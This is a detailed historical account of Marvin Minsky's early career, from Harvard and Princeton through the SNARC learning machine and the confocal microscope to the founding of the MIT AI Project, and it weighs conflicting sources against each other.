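# Marvin Minsky's career: Harvard, Princeton, the MIT AI Laboratory and the Media Lab

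## Education and early research, 1927–1958

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American mathematician who built one of the first machines that learned, helped to found artificial intelligence research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and won the 1969 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. He is important to the history of the field because he worked on both of its early approaches. He first imitated nerve cells in hardware, and in the mid-1950s he turned to writing out reasoning as steps that a computer could follow.

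An artificial neuron is a simple unit, in hardware or software, that receives signals and either passes one on or does not. A neural network consists of many such units connected together, and its behaviour changes as the connections strengthen or weaken. The stronger the connection between two units, the more often a signal in the first will set off the second. Reinforcement means making an action more likely by rewarding it. A rat that finds food after turning left will turn left more often, and a network can learn in a similar way if a reward strengthens the connections that were active just before it.

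Most of what is known about Minsky's student years comes from his own recollections decades later. The fullest account is a profile by Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who had met Minsky at Harvard in the late 1940s. The New Yorker printed it in December 1981, and Bernstein recalls writing it in *Marvin Minsky*, a filmed reminiscence. Minsky covered some of the same ground in a memoir and in interviews filmed in 2011. In *Memoir on Inventing the Confocal Scanning Microscope*, Minsky (1988) wrote that he had worked "without keeping notes or schedules" and that his account "may not all be accurate".

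Minsky was born in New York City on August 9, 1927, the son of an eye surgeon. (The Franklin Institute's *Marvin Minsky* gives 1929, which would make him fifteen when he joined the Navy.) He went to the Fieldston School and then, from 1941, to the Bronx High School of Science, where one of his schoolmates was Frank Rosenblatt, who later invented a learning machine called the perceptron. He spent his last year of school at Phillips Academy in Andover, Massachusetts. Minsky told Bernstein that he enlisted in the Navy after finishing at Andover in June 1945. The Academy of Achievement's *Marvin Minsky, Ph.D* and Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Marvin L. Minsky \*54* both start his service in 1944, but the later date is more likely to be right because he was at school until June 1945. The Navy sent him to the Great Lakes training centre for an electronics programme, and the war ended two months later.

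### Harvard and the topology thesis

Minsky entered Harvard in September 1946, nominally to study physics. He also talked his way into other people's laboratories. John Welsh, a professor of zoology, gave him a large, well-equipped room and the open problem of how the nerves in a crayfish claw work. Minsky mounted a claw on an apparatus that let him excite its nerves one at a time, and got it to reach down, pick up a pencil and wave it about. He doubted that this had much scientific value, but he learned which fibres had to fire to block another fibre's effect so that the claw would open.

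The psychologists worked in the basement of Memorial Hall. B. F. Skinner's group, which trained animals by rewarding them, was at the western end, and researchers studying the physiology of the senses were at the eastern end. Among the younger researchers between them, Minsky worked with George Miller on theories of learning and problem-solving and with J. C. R. Licklider on perception and models of the brain. Minsky admired how quickly Skinner's group could train an animal but thought the theory behind it was terrible, because it fitted curves to behaviour without explaining what went on inside the animal. To find an explanation, he imagined the brain as a mass of little relays, each with some probability of passing on a pulse, and looked for a way in which a reward could change those probabilities. This neural network with reinforcement led to SNARC, the learning machine that he and Dean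 Edmonds built in 1951. Donald Hebb, a psychologist in Montreal, published a similar theory in 1949, which Minsky said he had not known about.

By his final year, Minsky's physics grades were poor, and he hoped that a good thesis would make up for them. Harvard offered an undergraduate thesis in mathematics but not in physics. Minsky had taken enough courses to qualify, so he changed departments in his last semester and received a mathematics degree in 1950. The change probably explains why the Academy of Achievement and IEEE Computer Society's *Marvin Lee Minsky* list a physics degree, while most sources list mathematics. The Computer History Museum's *Marvin Minsky* gives the year as 1949, but Minsky dates his bachelor's thesis to 1950 in *Selected Publications of Marvin Minsky*, his memoir puts him in the class of 1950, and four years from September 1946 also end in 1950.

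The thesis had the title "A Generalization of Kakutani's Fixed-Point Theorem". A fixed-point theorem states that every rearrangement of a certain kind must leave at least one point where it was. The standard example is due to the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer: stretch and stir a flat disc continuously, without carrying any of it over the edge, and some point ends exactly where it began. (The same claim fails for the surface of a sphere. Send every point to the one directly opposite and nothing stays put.)

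Minsky's problem belonged to a related family of theorems, about places where a continuously varying quantity takes equal values. The most famous is the Borsuk–Ulam theorem. According to *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* (2018), it implies that at every moment two opposite points on the earth have the same temperature and pressure. When Minsky described this result in 2011, he credited it to Whitney, a Harvard professor, but Karol Borsuk proved it in 1933.

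Shizuo Kakutani, a mathematician at Yale, had extended the result from two points to three. As Minsky described it, there are always three points on the earth that have the same temperature and form an equilateral triangle. The corners of Kakutani's triangle lie in three perpendicular directions from the centre, and he wanted it for a problem about boxes. If the "temperature" in each direction is the width of a solid convex body measured in that direction, then three perpendicular directions with equal widths give a cube that fits snugly round the body. *Real-valued mappings of spheres* (Floyd, 1955) cites Kakutani's 1942 paper on such cubes.

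Counting equations shows why Minsky suspected that Kakutani's result could be extended to other triangles. A triangle of fixed shape sliding over a globe has three degrees of freedom: two for the position of the first corner and one for rotation about that corner. Equal temperature at all three corners, f(x₁) = f(x₂) = f(x₃), is only two equations, so one degree of freedom is left over, whether or not the triangle is equilateral. A proof still needs topology, because counting alone doesn't guarantee a solution (x² = −1 is one equation in one unknown, but no real number solves it).

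In 2011 Minsky told Web of Stories, an archive of filmed interviews, that temperature and humidity both match at Kakutani's three points. By the same count, that would take four equations, and the claim is false. If the two quantities are two of a point's three coordinates, for example, at most two points on a sphere share both. Thirty years earlier, Minsky had given Bernstein the correct version, with temperature alone.

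Minsky extended the result to the triangle formed by three corners of a square, and then to any triangle formed by three corners of a regular pentagon. The work took him a couple of months and led him to a higher dimension, where he used arguments about knots. He could not prove the result for an arbitrary triangle, which he said "always haunted" him. Others later did, and *Dvoretzky type theorems for multivariate polynomials and sections of convex bodies* (2010) records the case of any three points on the ordinary sphere as settled.

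Andrew Gleason, a mathematician only six years older than Minsky, was the most important reader of his thesis. Gleason had already impressed him with a plan for solving Hilbert's fifth problem, a deep question about groups that also have a geometric structure. (Minsky told Bernstein that the plan had three steps of three years each, but in a later interview with the Academy of Achievement he gave the total as eight years.) After reading the thesis, Gleason told him, "You are a mathematician," and said he should therefore go to Princeton.

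The manuscript has disappeared, so nobody can now check the proof. The best outside evidence for it is a theorem that Freeman Dyson, then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, proved next. *Inscribed squares of level sets of functions on the sphere* (2026) states Dyson's theorem as showing that every continuous function on the sphere takes the same value at the four corners of some square inscribed in a great circle. Making four values equal imposes three equations, and such a square has three degrees of freedom, so Dyson's theorem used the one degree of freedom that Minsky's had left. Minsky told Bernstein that he had shown Dyson his proof, but by 2011, in Web of Stories' *Freeman Dyson proves what I couldn't*, he no longer remembered how Dyson had heard about it. He said that Dyson's paper, published in 1951, named him and Kakutani as having started the problem. He deserves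 some trust on this point because he had looked the paper up the day before.

Reading it also discouraged him. Dyson was plainly better at this sort of topology, so Minsky saw no reason to continue with it.

### Princeton and Tufts

Solomon Lefschetz ran the Princeton mathematics department like a club. It admitted a handful of graduate students a year, mostly by invitation, and gave them no examinations. The graduate school still required grades, and when Minsky saw his transcript, he found a row of A's, many of them in courses he had never taken. Lefschetz believed that a person either was a mathematician or was not, and that how much mathematics the person already knew hardly mattered.

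For three years Minsky spent much of his time in a common room that Lefschetz had set aside for the students. They played go, chess and games they had invented, and talked about all kinds of mathematics. His fellow students included John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and John McCarthy. Minsky studied topology for a while, then began building vacuum-tube circuits with Edmonds, a physics student who was good at electronics. In the summer of 1952 he worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories for Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

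In 1953 a group setting up a department of systems analysis at Tufts, near Boston, offered Minsky a post in which he could do whatever he liked. He finished his Princeton thesis there, on how networks of nerve cells might learn, and received the doctorate in 1954. Soon afterwards, by Minsky's account, Senator Joseph McCarthy attacked several members of the Tufts group and it lost its funding.

### The Society of Fellows and the confocal microscope

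Gleason helped Minsky again by nominating him for the Harvard Society of Fellows, with support from Shannon, John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener. A Junior Fellow could work on anything for three years, without students or supervisors, but had to attend dinner on Monday evenings. This suited Minsky, who wanted a general theory of intelligence and didn't fit into any department. The Academy of Achievement says the fellowship lasted until 1958, but the Franklin Institute's dates, 1954 to 1957, match the three-year term.

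Minsky's main physical product of those years was a microscope. He wanted to see how brain cells connect to one another, which no existing method allowed. The Golgi stain colors a few nerve cells completely and leaves the rest invisible. When every cell is stained, light scatters off all of the densely packed tissue at once and blurs the image.

His remedy was to look at one point at a time, with a pinhole on either side of the specimen. A lamp shines through the first pinhole, and a lens focuses the light onto a single point inside the tissue. The rest of the specimen gets far less light than it would in an ordinary microscope. On the far side, a second lens focuses the light from the chosen point onto the second pinhole, and it passes through to a detector.

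The second lens also focuses stray light from a point a little above or below the chosen one, but in front of the second pinhole or behind it. This light forms a disc on the plate, which stops nearly all of it. If the disc is ten times as wide as the hole, about a hundredth of the light gets through. Light from the same depth but off to one side comes to a sharp focus on the plate beside the hole, so the plate stops that as well. The detector therefore measures very nearly the brightness of one point at one depth. The Scientist's *The Confocal Microscope* describes the result as "optical slices" through thick tissue. The name "confocal" comes from the shared focus of the pinhole and the lens.

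The microscope examined one point at a time, so forming an image meant moving that point across the specimen. Minsky did this by keeping the lenses still and shaking the specimen on a platform. Two strips of spring metal held the platform up, and electromagnets drove it back and forth. He displayed the signal on a military surplus radar screen, and each picture took about ten seconds. The instrument could separate points less than a micrometre apart. Visitors were unimpressed, and Minsky later blamed the screen, which was so large that the image never looked sharp.

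The microscope's date is secure because, while writing the memoir, Minsky found the rusted device and a carbon copy of a letter describing it to his brother-in-law, a patent attorney, dated November 18, 1955. The patent followed in December 1961 and was the only thing he published about the microscope at the time. Alan Boyde, introducing the memoir, noted that groups at Yale, Oxford and Amsterdam later developed the same concept extensively. Minsky had planned to pair the microscope with a fine mechanical probe for plucking at structures inside cells. He built the probe but never used it because by 1956 he was busy with other work.

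### Dartmouth and the geometry proof

McCarthy, who had coined the name "artificial intelligence", was now teaching at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. He, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of research on the subject there. They based their proposal on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every aspect of learning and intelligence. The foundation gave $7,500, and the meeting took place in the summer of 1956.

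That spring Minsky had been rereading Euclid. He noticed that the hundreds of theorems fall into a few types, and that Euclid has a few favourite methods for each. To show that two angles are equal, for example, one can show that they sit in matching positions in congruent triangles (triangles with the same sides and angles). Minsky wrote these methods down as instructions. He had no computer, so he followed them on paper, as a machine would, to try to prove one of Euclid's first theorems, which states that if two sides of a triangle are equal, so are the angles at its base.

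Call the triangle ABC, with the apex at B and AB equal to BC. The goal is to show that the angle at A equals the angle at C. The instructions lead the machine to look for a triangle containing each angle. It finds triangle ABC for the first and triangle CBA for the second, and compares them corner by corner, A with C, B with B and C with A:

- Side AB in the first corresponds to side CB in the second. They are equal, because the problem states it.
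- Side BC corresponds to side BA. They are equal for the same reason.
- The angle between those sides is the angle at B in both cases, so it equals itself.

Two sides and the angle between them are equal in both triangles, so the triangles are congruent and their remaining corresponding parts are equal. The angle at A in the first triangle therefore equals the corresponding angle at C in the second, which completes the proof.

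Minsky said that he nearly jumped out of his chair. He had expected a long search for the textbook proof, which needs extra lines. He remembered Euclid as dropping a perpendicular from B, but Euclid extends the two equal sides below the base and compares triangles drawn there. The short proof was new to Minsky, although the geometer Pappus of Alexandria had found it some six hundred years after Euclid. People tend to overlook it because ABC and CBA are obviously the same triangle, and comparing a triangle with itself seems pointless. Nothing in the instructions ruled out that comparison, and Minsky attributed the machine's originality to its ignorance.

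It is unclear how far that conclusion applies, since the "machine" was Minsky working by hand, and he knew what counted as success. He next tried to prove that a triangle with two equal angle bisectors has two equal sides, but failed both with the instructions and on his own. A firmer test came from IBM, where Rochester had recruited a young physicist, Herbert Gelernter, to write a real program. It was working by 1959 and produced Pappus's proof of the base-angle theorem.

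Documents from the time bear out the outline of this story. Minsky wrote a memorandum on the subject, *Notes on the Geometry Problem, Parts I and II* (1956), and his publication list describes a 1959 conference paper as containing the hand-simulated proof, so it was in print within three years. *Exploration Systems and Syntactic Processes*, a typescript in the papers of Ray Solomonoff, who was also at Dartmouth, contains more of Minsky's thinking. In it he proposed that a geometry machine should draw diagrams as students do. Before trying to prove that two angles are equal, the machine would measure them in the diagram and drop the idea if they clearly differed. If they matched, it would redraw the diagram with other lengths and angles to check that the match was not an accident of the drawing. He thought that writing a program as capable as a good high-school student would be laborious but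 not very difficult.

In 1957 Minsky joined the staff of Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre that MIT ran at Lexington, Massachusetts, and worked there with Oliver Selfridge, one of the first people to study pattern recognition by computer. He already had a connection to the laboratory, since his report "Heuristic Aspects of the Artificial Intelligence Problem" has a Lincoln number and is dated December 1956, when he was still a Junior Fellow. MIT made him an assistant professor in 1958. The Academy of Achievement says the appointment was in electrical engineering and computer science, but the Franklin Institute says it was in mathematics, and *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, which a journal received in October 1960, still gives his address as the Department of Mathematics. McCarthy had come to MIT the year before him, and the two soon started the AI Project.

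## The SNARC learning machine and the Princeton thesis

SNARC, the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, was Minsky's attempt to build the network he had imagined as an undergraduate. "Stochastic" means that the machine's behavior depended partly on chance. "Analog" means that it stored what it learned in knob positions, which can take any value in a range, rather than as digits.

The design started from a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a mathematical prodigy. Their artificial neuron fires when enough of its inputs are active at once. A unit with two inputs computes "and" if it needs both of them, and "or" if it needs only one. An input that blocks firing provides "not", and these three operations can be combined to build any logical function. A loop of units can also keep a signal circulating, which gives the network a memory. Minsky recalled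 in *How I became interested in neural networks* that he found the paper through Nicolas Rashevsky, whose journal had printed it. He said in *My early methods for testing neural networks* that the theory covered any machine but gave no details, and he wanted a particular machine that would learn from experience.

Minsky's units passed signals on with some probability, whereas a McCulloch–Pitts unit always responds to the same inputs in the same way. A reward raised that probability in the units that had just passed a signal on. In his 1961 survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky wrote that reinforcement does not start any behaviour but only selects what the trainer likes from what has already happened. The machine therefore needed chance to produce new behaviour for the trainer to reward.

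### Building the machine

Minsky worked out a design at Harvard in about 1949 and later sent a proposal to George Miller, who asked why they didn't just try it. Miller raised a couple of thousand dollars. Minsky told Bernstein that the money came from the Office of Naval Research, but thirty years later, in *Building my randomly wired neural network machine*, he named the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. The Navy is the likelier funder, since the earlier account is much closer to the event and Minsky was unsure of other details in the later one. There he first dated the machine to the summer of 1952, then corrected this to 1951 because he had spent the summer of 1952 at Bell Laboratories.

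That correction is right, since the summer at Bell was in 1952. Minsky and Edmonds were both Princeton graduate students when they went to Harvard to build the machine. *A brief history of AI* (2021) says two Harvard undergraduates built it in the summer of 1950, but Minsky had graduated by then. History of Information's *Marvin Minsky's SNARC, Possibly the First Artificial Self-Learning Machine* dates the work to January 1952 and calls Minsky a Harvard graduate student. The mistake probably comes from his report on the hardware, which is dated January 1952 and has the name of the Harvard Psychological Laboratories on it.

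The reported number of vacuum tubes also varies by a factor of ten. *A brief history of AI* gives 3,000, a figure that other accounts repeat, but Minsky told Bernstein there were 300. His design needed six tubes for each of forty units, or 240, which leaves about 60 for everything else. A total of 3,000 would mean 75 tubes per unit, and the one surviving unit clearly has fewer.

Minsky showed that unit to the camera in Web of Stories' *Show and tell* and explained how the machine learned. The whole machine was about as big as a grand piano. Before a run, the builders connected the forty units at random on a large plugboard. Learning then went as follows:

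1. A signal reaches a unit. The position of the unit's knob, a volume control, sets the probability that the signal will get through, from zero when the knob is right down to one when it is fully up.
2. If the signal gets through, it charges a capacitor, a component that stores electricity. The charge drains away through a resistor over a few seconds, so it serves as a fading record that the unit has fired.
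3. If the machine does something the trainer likes, the trainer presses a button. A motor starts and pulls a chain that runs to all forty knobs.
4. Between the chain and each knob is a magnetic clutch, which engages only if the capacitor still holds some charge. The chain therefore turns the knobs of units that fired recently and leaves the others where they were. The more recently a unit fired, the further its knob moves.

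The capacitor was the unit's short-term memory, and the knob was its long-term memory. Minsky and Edmonds machined the clutches themselves and drove them with a surplus automatic pilot from a B-24 bomber. According to The Scientist, an outside circuit could give the reward in place of the button.

A capacitor draining through a resistor loses the same fraction of its charge every second, so its record of a unit's firing fades exponentially. Suppose, for illustration, that a reward arriving t seconds after a unit fired turns that unit's knob up by 0.10 × e^(−t/3). The knob rises by 0.072 if the unit fired one second before the reward, and by 0.019 if it fired five seconds before. If both knobs start at 0.50, five such rewards bring the first to 0.86 and the second to 0.59.

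The machine had a weakness because it went only by time. If the signal five seconds earlier was the one that mattered and the later one was an accident, the machine would still favour the later one. It could come to favour the useful unit only over many runs, if that unit fired before nearly every reward and the accidental one did not.

### The maze trials

Minsky and Edmonds tested the machine on a maze. A "rat" was a signal that had to find its way from one point in the network to a chosen end point. It wandered at first, and rewards then made the correct choices more likely. Lights showed observers its position. In 2011 Minsky also said he had built a copy of a maze of Shannon's, but it isn't clear how that maze connected to the lights. The Scientist reports that the rats began to make fewer wrong turns, but says it is unclear exactly how the builders tracked them.

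An electronic accident in the design let two or three rats run at once. If one found a good path, the others tended to follow it, probably because all the rats shared the same forty knobs, so a reward one earned changed the odds for all. Minsky told Bernstein that he and Edmonds "sort of quit science for a while" to watch.

The machine also kept working when parts failed. At the time, even a radio with twenty tubes broke down often. If each tube has a 99 per cent chance of working on a given day (an invented figure), all the tubes in a twenty-tube radio will work on about four days in five, but all the tubes in a three-hundred-tube machine will work on only about one day in twenty. Minsky doubted that he and Edmonds ever found all the faults, but he thought this didn't matter because, with random wiring, no single unit was essential.

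The only evidence of how well SNARC learned is Minsky's word and a general description. In his list of selected publications, Minsky describes the report of January 8, 1952 as an account of the hardware, and he lists no paper on the trials. It seems that nobody published a learning curve or a comparison with runs in which nobody pressed the button. This lack is awkward because in 1961 Minsky rejected a claim about another learning program on the ground that one would first want to see it do better than chance.

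Minsky said in 2011 that the machine learned slowly and could learn some things but not others. Almost as soon as the first experiments were over, he concluded that the theory behind it wasn't good enough because, as he had told Bernstein, the machine behaved more or less at random without a reward, and it could never form a plan. He called it "basically Skinnerian", although Skinner, with whom he often talked while building it, never took much interest.

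In *Learning machine theories after SNARC*, Minsky recalled lending the machine to some students at Dartmouth. When he asked for it about ten years later, no one could find it. Only a single unit and photographs survive, so nobody can now repeat the trials.

### In what sense it was first

SNARC cannot have been the first machine to learn a maze, since Minsky copied Shannon's maze. Shannon's machine used relays, which are electrically operated switches, to record the direction in which a mechanical mouse had last left each square. On the next run, the mouse could go straight to the goal. SNARC only became more likely to take the route, without keeping such a record of it.

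SNARC also had a rival in Britain, where the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter, who built small robots he called tortoises, published an article titled "A Machine That Learns" in August 1951, the summer when Minsky and Edmonds were at work. Brooks includes it among his historical documents in *Interesting Stuff for Download*. Shannon's machine alone refutes the suggestion in History of Information that SNARC may have been the first artificial machine to teach itself.

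Minsky claimed more narrowly that SNARC was the first "connectionist" learning machine, meaning one that stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections in a network. This is plausible, because McCulloch and Pitts had not built a machine and Shannon's relays were not a network of artificial neurons.

### The doctoral thesis

Minsky proposed giving the network a second memory so that the machine could plan, and he developed the idea in his Princeton dissertation, *Theory of Neural-Analog Reinforcement Systems* (1954). (The dissertation appears in his publication list as "Neural Nets and the Brain Model Problem".) After each response, the second memory recorded what the stimulus had been. In a new situation, the machine could search this memory for the probable results of different reactions and avoid a reaction with unpleasant associations.

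Suppose a left turn at a junction in a maze has led to a dead end. At that junction, SNARC could only turn left or right according to its current odds. A machine with the second memory could look up what followed the left turn last time and go right instead.

In *My PhD thesis on learning machines*, Minsky (2011) recalled that his thesis was 300 or 400 pages long, though he said he was hazy about its contents. He said it first dealt with how neurons could reason by forming hypotheses and testing their predictions. Shorter, more speculative chapters then described networks designed to monitor several streams of data and predict what came next. His publication list credits the thesis with new theorems on learning in neural networks and on changes at synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. It also mentions secondary reinforcement and "circulating dynamic storage", in which memory takes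 the form of signals going round loops.

He returned to several of these subjects in the 1961 survey, where he gave the mathematics of a simple case. An animal must turn left or right, and p is its probability of turning right. If it turns right and gets a reward, the new probability is

p′ = θp + (1 − θ),

where θ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If it turns right and the trainer disapproves, the new probability is p′ = θp. With θ = 0.9 and p = 0.50, a reward raises p to 0.55 and a second reward raises it to 0.595. Each reward closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, so p can never pass it. A small θ makes the animal learn fast, and a θ close to 1 makes it learn slowly but protects it from being misled by a few odd results.

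Minsky showed that this rule amounts to averaging past results, with the recent ones counting most. He had a low opinion of the behaviour it produces. If the food is on the right 70 per cent of the time, p settles at around 0.7, and the animal finds the food on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of trials. It would find the food on 70 per cent of trials if it always turned right.

Another difficulty is that a trainer who rewards only complete solutions gives the machine very little to learn from. To provide secondary reinforcement, Minsky proposed an extra device that learns which signals from the surroundings tend to accompany a reward, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to respond to a bell. When one of those signals appears, the device issues its own reward, so the machine can be rewarded for partial progress on a problem. Minsky warned that the machine's values could drift, and it could come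 to reward itself for the wrong things.

Planning needs one more device, which predicts the result of a proposed action in a given situation. The machine can then evaluate the predicted result as though it were real, and choose between actions without trying them. The predicting device can also learn by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct prediction. Minsky suggested an extra reward for correct predictions about something new, which he thought might produce a sort of curiosity.

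Minsky's thesis committee consisted of von Neumann, the statistician John Tukey and A. W. Tucker, who had succeeded Lefschetz as chairman. Tucker told von Neumann that the work seemed very interesting, but that he couldn't evaluate it and didn't know whether it should count as mathematics. "Well, if it isn't now, it will be someday," von Neumann replied, and he advised encouraging it. Bernstein heard the story from Minsky, who had heard it from Tucker, so the exact words are uncertain.

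University Microfilms of Ann Arbor issued Minsky's thesis as number 9438 in its dissertation series, and scans are now online. Minsky said in 2011 that the thesis had never been published, that there were two or three copies, and that no one had really looked at it, but he underestimated the number of copies. Other works still cite it occasionally, including *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

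### Leaving random networks

For a time Minsky hoped that a big enough random network, with enough loops for memory, "might get lucky" and acquire the ability to imagine things. He came to think that either the idea was bad or it would take thousands or millions of neurons, and he could not afford to build a machine of that size.

Minsky also didn't expect a computer to help. The machine Howard Aiken had built at Harvard could store only about a hundred numbers, and von Neumann's new one in Princeton about a thousand. Minsky thought they were too small for interesting learning, and he was also afraid of their complexity. Rochester's experience seemed to support his view. Rochester simulated a network of several hundred neurons on an IBM 701 and brought a cubic foot of printouts to the Dartmouth meeting, but he could see nothing happening in them. Minsky commented that someone who didn't know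 what to look for might miss the evidence even if it was there.

By 1961 he had a stronger objection, which he called the credit-assignment problem and which did not depend on the size of the network. A game of chess may involve a million small decisions but ends in a single win or loss, so it is hard to know which decisions deserve the credit. Giving each a millionth of the credit works only if the decisions are nearly independent, and Minsky argued that the machine can then solve only weak problems. SNARC's fading capacitors handled the problem crudely, by giving most of the credit to whatever had happened last.

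Minsky's best evidence was a program by R. M. Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs. It generated random programs of 64 instructions and, when one succeeded, made each of its instructions more likely to appear again. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. An instruction is useful only in combination with others, so rewarding each one separately taught the program very little. Minsky concluded that learning machines needed problems divided into parts, with a reward for each part, and he complained that many people working on random networks did not see this as urgent.

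Today's large networks support Minsky's view about size. SNARC had forty adjustable knobs, while a large language model has billions of adjustable connection strengths. Benjamin Lindquist, a historian at MIT whom Zewe (2026) interviewed in *Q&A*, traces today's deep-learning models back to the randomness that engineers deliberately put into early AI. But SNARC lacked more than size. Engineers now plan the wiring, and although the connection strengths start out random, training calculates how a small change in each one would affect the network's error and adjusts it accordingly, rather than giving a general reward to whatever fired recently. This is a workable answer to credit assignment, at least within the network, which Minsky did not have in the 1950s. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next piece of a text, which is close to what he had wanted his networks to do with streams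 of data.

When Minsky explained his change of direction in 2011, he put more weight on Ray Solomonoff, who held that the best way to predict how something will continue is to find the simplest program that would have produced it so far. Given 01010101, for example, "repeat 01" is simpler than "write 01 four times and then only zeros", so the next two digits should be 0 and 1. No systematic method can always find the simplest program, but the theory defined a good prediction without mentioning neurons. Minsky decided that one should likewise first settle what an intelligent machine has to do, then what machinery could do it, and only then ask how nerve cells might do it, as he said in Web of Stories' *Why I changed from bottom-up to top-down thinking*.

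In Web of Stories' *The end of my PhD on learning machines*, Minsky dated this change to 1956 or 1957 and then, a few minutes later, to about 1954, when he finished the thesis. The geometry memorandum shows that he was working in the new way by 1956. He acknowledged that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw had begun programming high-level reasoning before he did and that he adopted some of their ideas. He said that after Solomonoff's insight he "stopped working on neural nets entirely", but his publication list includes a 1961 paper with Selfridge, "Learning in random nets".

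## The MIT AI Project and Laboratory, and the book Perceptrons

The AI Project began in 1958 with a conversation in an MIT corridor. Minsky and McCarthy, then assistant professors of mathematics, ran into Jerome Wiesner, the director of MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, and told him they wanted an artificial intelligence laboratory. McCarthy (1989), in *An Interview with John McCarthy*, recalled asking for a room, a keypunch (a machine for punching programs onto cards) and two programmers. Wiesner replied, "How about six graduate students?" His laboratory had agreed to support six mathematics students and didn't know what to do with them. It could afford them because it had an open-ended contract with the armed services.

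Others remembered the bargain differently. In Minsky's version, from Web of Stories' *Setting up the AI lab with John McCarthy*, he and McCarthy wanted students, and Wiesner sent them to people who found them a room and computer time. Minsky thought Wiesner had just become president of MIT, but that happened in 1971. Joel Moses, who joined the group later, told Chiou, Music and colleagues (2001) that they asked for $50,000 and got it on the spot. His account appears in *A Marriage of Convenience*, a history that four MIT students based largely on interviews. McCarthy's version is the best of the three because he was there and remembered the most detail. He also read the transcript afterwards, and wrote in a letter in SAILDART (1990), an archive of Stanford computer files, that it had very few errors, though a few changed the meaning.

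### The founding date

Sources date the founding of the MIT group to 1958, 1959 or 1970. The group existed in 1958, since *Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Minsky's progress report of January 15, 1959, cites memoranda that the "Artificial Intelligence Project" had produced between September and November. Chiou and colleagues and NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* give the usual official date of 1959, which may come from the January report.

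The 1970 date refers to a separate laboratory. Until then the group belonged to a larger programme, Project MAC, and Minsky and Papert (1969), in *1968–1969 Progress Report*, still used that name for work done as late as February 1970. Chiou and colleagues say the decision to separate was made in 1970. Wiesner (1971), by then provost, formally announced it in a letter to the faculty on January 25 of the following year.

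### Logic and heuristics

The January 1959 report lists thirteen members, including Shannon and Rochester. The group meant to program computers to handle abstractions directly, "rather than by simulating hypothetical physiological structures". Minsky had already turned to this approach by 1956.

Minsky and McCarthy both wanted to know how a mind does common-sense reasoning. But Minsky explained in his 1983 *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition* that McCarthy looked for logical foundations, while he himself was more interested in brains and in heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a search. McCarthy proposed an "advice taker", a program that people could instruct by telling it facts. Given the facts that McCarthy was at his desk, that his car was at home and that cars can reach the airport, the program should work out how he could get there. To write such programs, McCarthy designed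 LISP, a programming language for handling symbols rather than just numbers.

McCarthy also wanted to prove that programs were correct. He gave an example in the project's report for January 1960, McCarthy and Minsky's *Artificial Intelligence*. A program starts with three numbers, n, m and p. If m equals n, it returns p. Otherwise, it adds 1 to m, multiplies p by the new m and repeats. Starting from n = 5, m = 3 and p = 1, it reaches m = 4 and p = 4, then m = 5 and p = 20, and returns 20.

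The general answer is p × n!/m!, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. When m equals n, this formula gives p, as it should. Otherwise, each step multiplies both p and m! by the same number, so the formula's value stays the same. The formula is therefore right whenever the program stops, and nobody has to test it case by case.

Minsky was more interested in problems with too many possibilities to check. He told the Boston broadcaster WGBH to imagine a tree in which every limb has 30 branches and every branch has 30 twigs. Four levels give about a million possibilities, and six give nearly a billion. A heuristic prunes the tree to the branches that look most promising.

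His student James Slagle did this for calculus. Slagle's program, SAINT, found integrals, which often requires guessing a substitution that will make the problem easier. One of Slagle's examples was the integral of x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2):

1. The expression isn't on the program's list of standard integrals, so SAINT substitutes x = sin y. The problem becomes the integral of tan⁴ y.
2. There are now several ways to continue. Substituting z = tan(y/2) gives 32z⁴/((1 + z²)(1 − z²)⁴), while z = tan y gives z⁴/(1 + z²). SAINT tries the simpler expression first.
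3. Division turns z⁴/(1 + z²) into z² − 1 + 1/(1 + z²). SAINT can integrate each term, and gets z³/3 − z + arctan z.
4. It reverses the substitutions to give the answer in terms of x.

Slagle tried SAINT on 86 problems, 54 of them from MIT's first-year examinations, and it solved all but two. Slagle wrote the program himself, and Minsky supervised him. Minsky observed that once Slagle had shown how to do these problems, they no longer seemed to need much intelligence, and he wondered why students took so long to learn to do them.

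### Time-sharing and Project MAC

In the 1950s a programmer handed over a stack of punched cards and might wait a day for the result. Jerome Saltzer, who worked on MIT's computer systems, told Chiou and colleagues that AI research needed a dozen tries an hour. In January 1959 McCarthy proposed time-sharing, in which a large computer switches quickly between several people at terminals and works for one while another is thinking.

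Minsky later listed time-sharing among the AI laboratories' innovations, but he did not claim credit for the idea or the machine. At MIT, at least, the idea came from McCarthy. Fernando Corbató, of the university's Computation Center, built the system that MIT first demonstrated in November 1961. The AI group did not have its own system until about 1967, when two of its young programmers, Richard Greenblatt and Stewart Nelson, wrote one. They had at first hated the idea of sharing a computer, and Nelson is said to have threatened to destroy the machine. Their system had no passwords, and any user could read or change anyone else's files.

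Time-sharing was also the reason McCarthy left. A committee he led recommended that MIT buy a large computer for time-sharing, but IBM hinted that it might provide one cheaply, and MIT asked for a new study of demand. McCarthy compared this to asking ditch-diggers whether there was a demand for steam shovels. He moved to Stanford in the autumn of 1962 and started another AI laboratory there. Minsky's *Artificial Intelligence* (1963), the group's progress report for January 1963, says that McCarthy was already at Stanford, so Minsky must have been wrong when he put the move around 1964 in his 1983 account.

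That report also shows that the project relied on grants from the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. Later in 1963, Licklider, who had worked with Minsky at Harvard, was distributing money for computer research at the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). He encouraged MIT to set up Project MAC, which brought the university's computer researchers together. ARPA provided $2.2 million to start it, and a third of the budget, about $730,000, went to the AI group.

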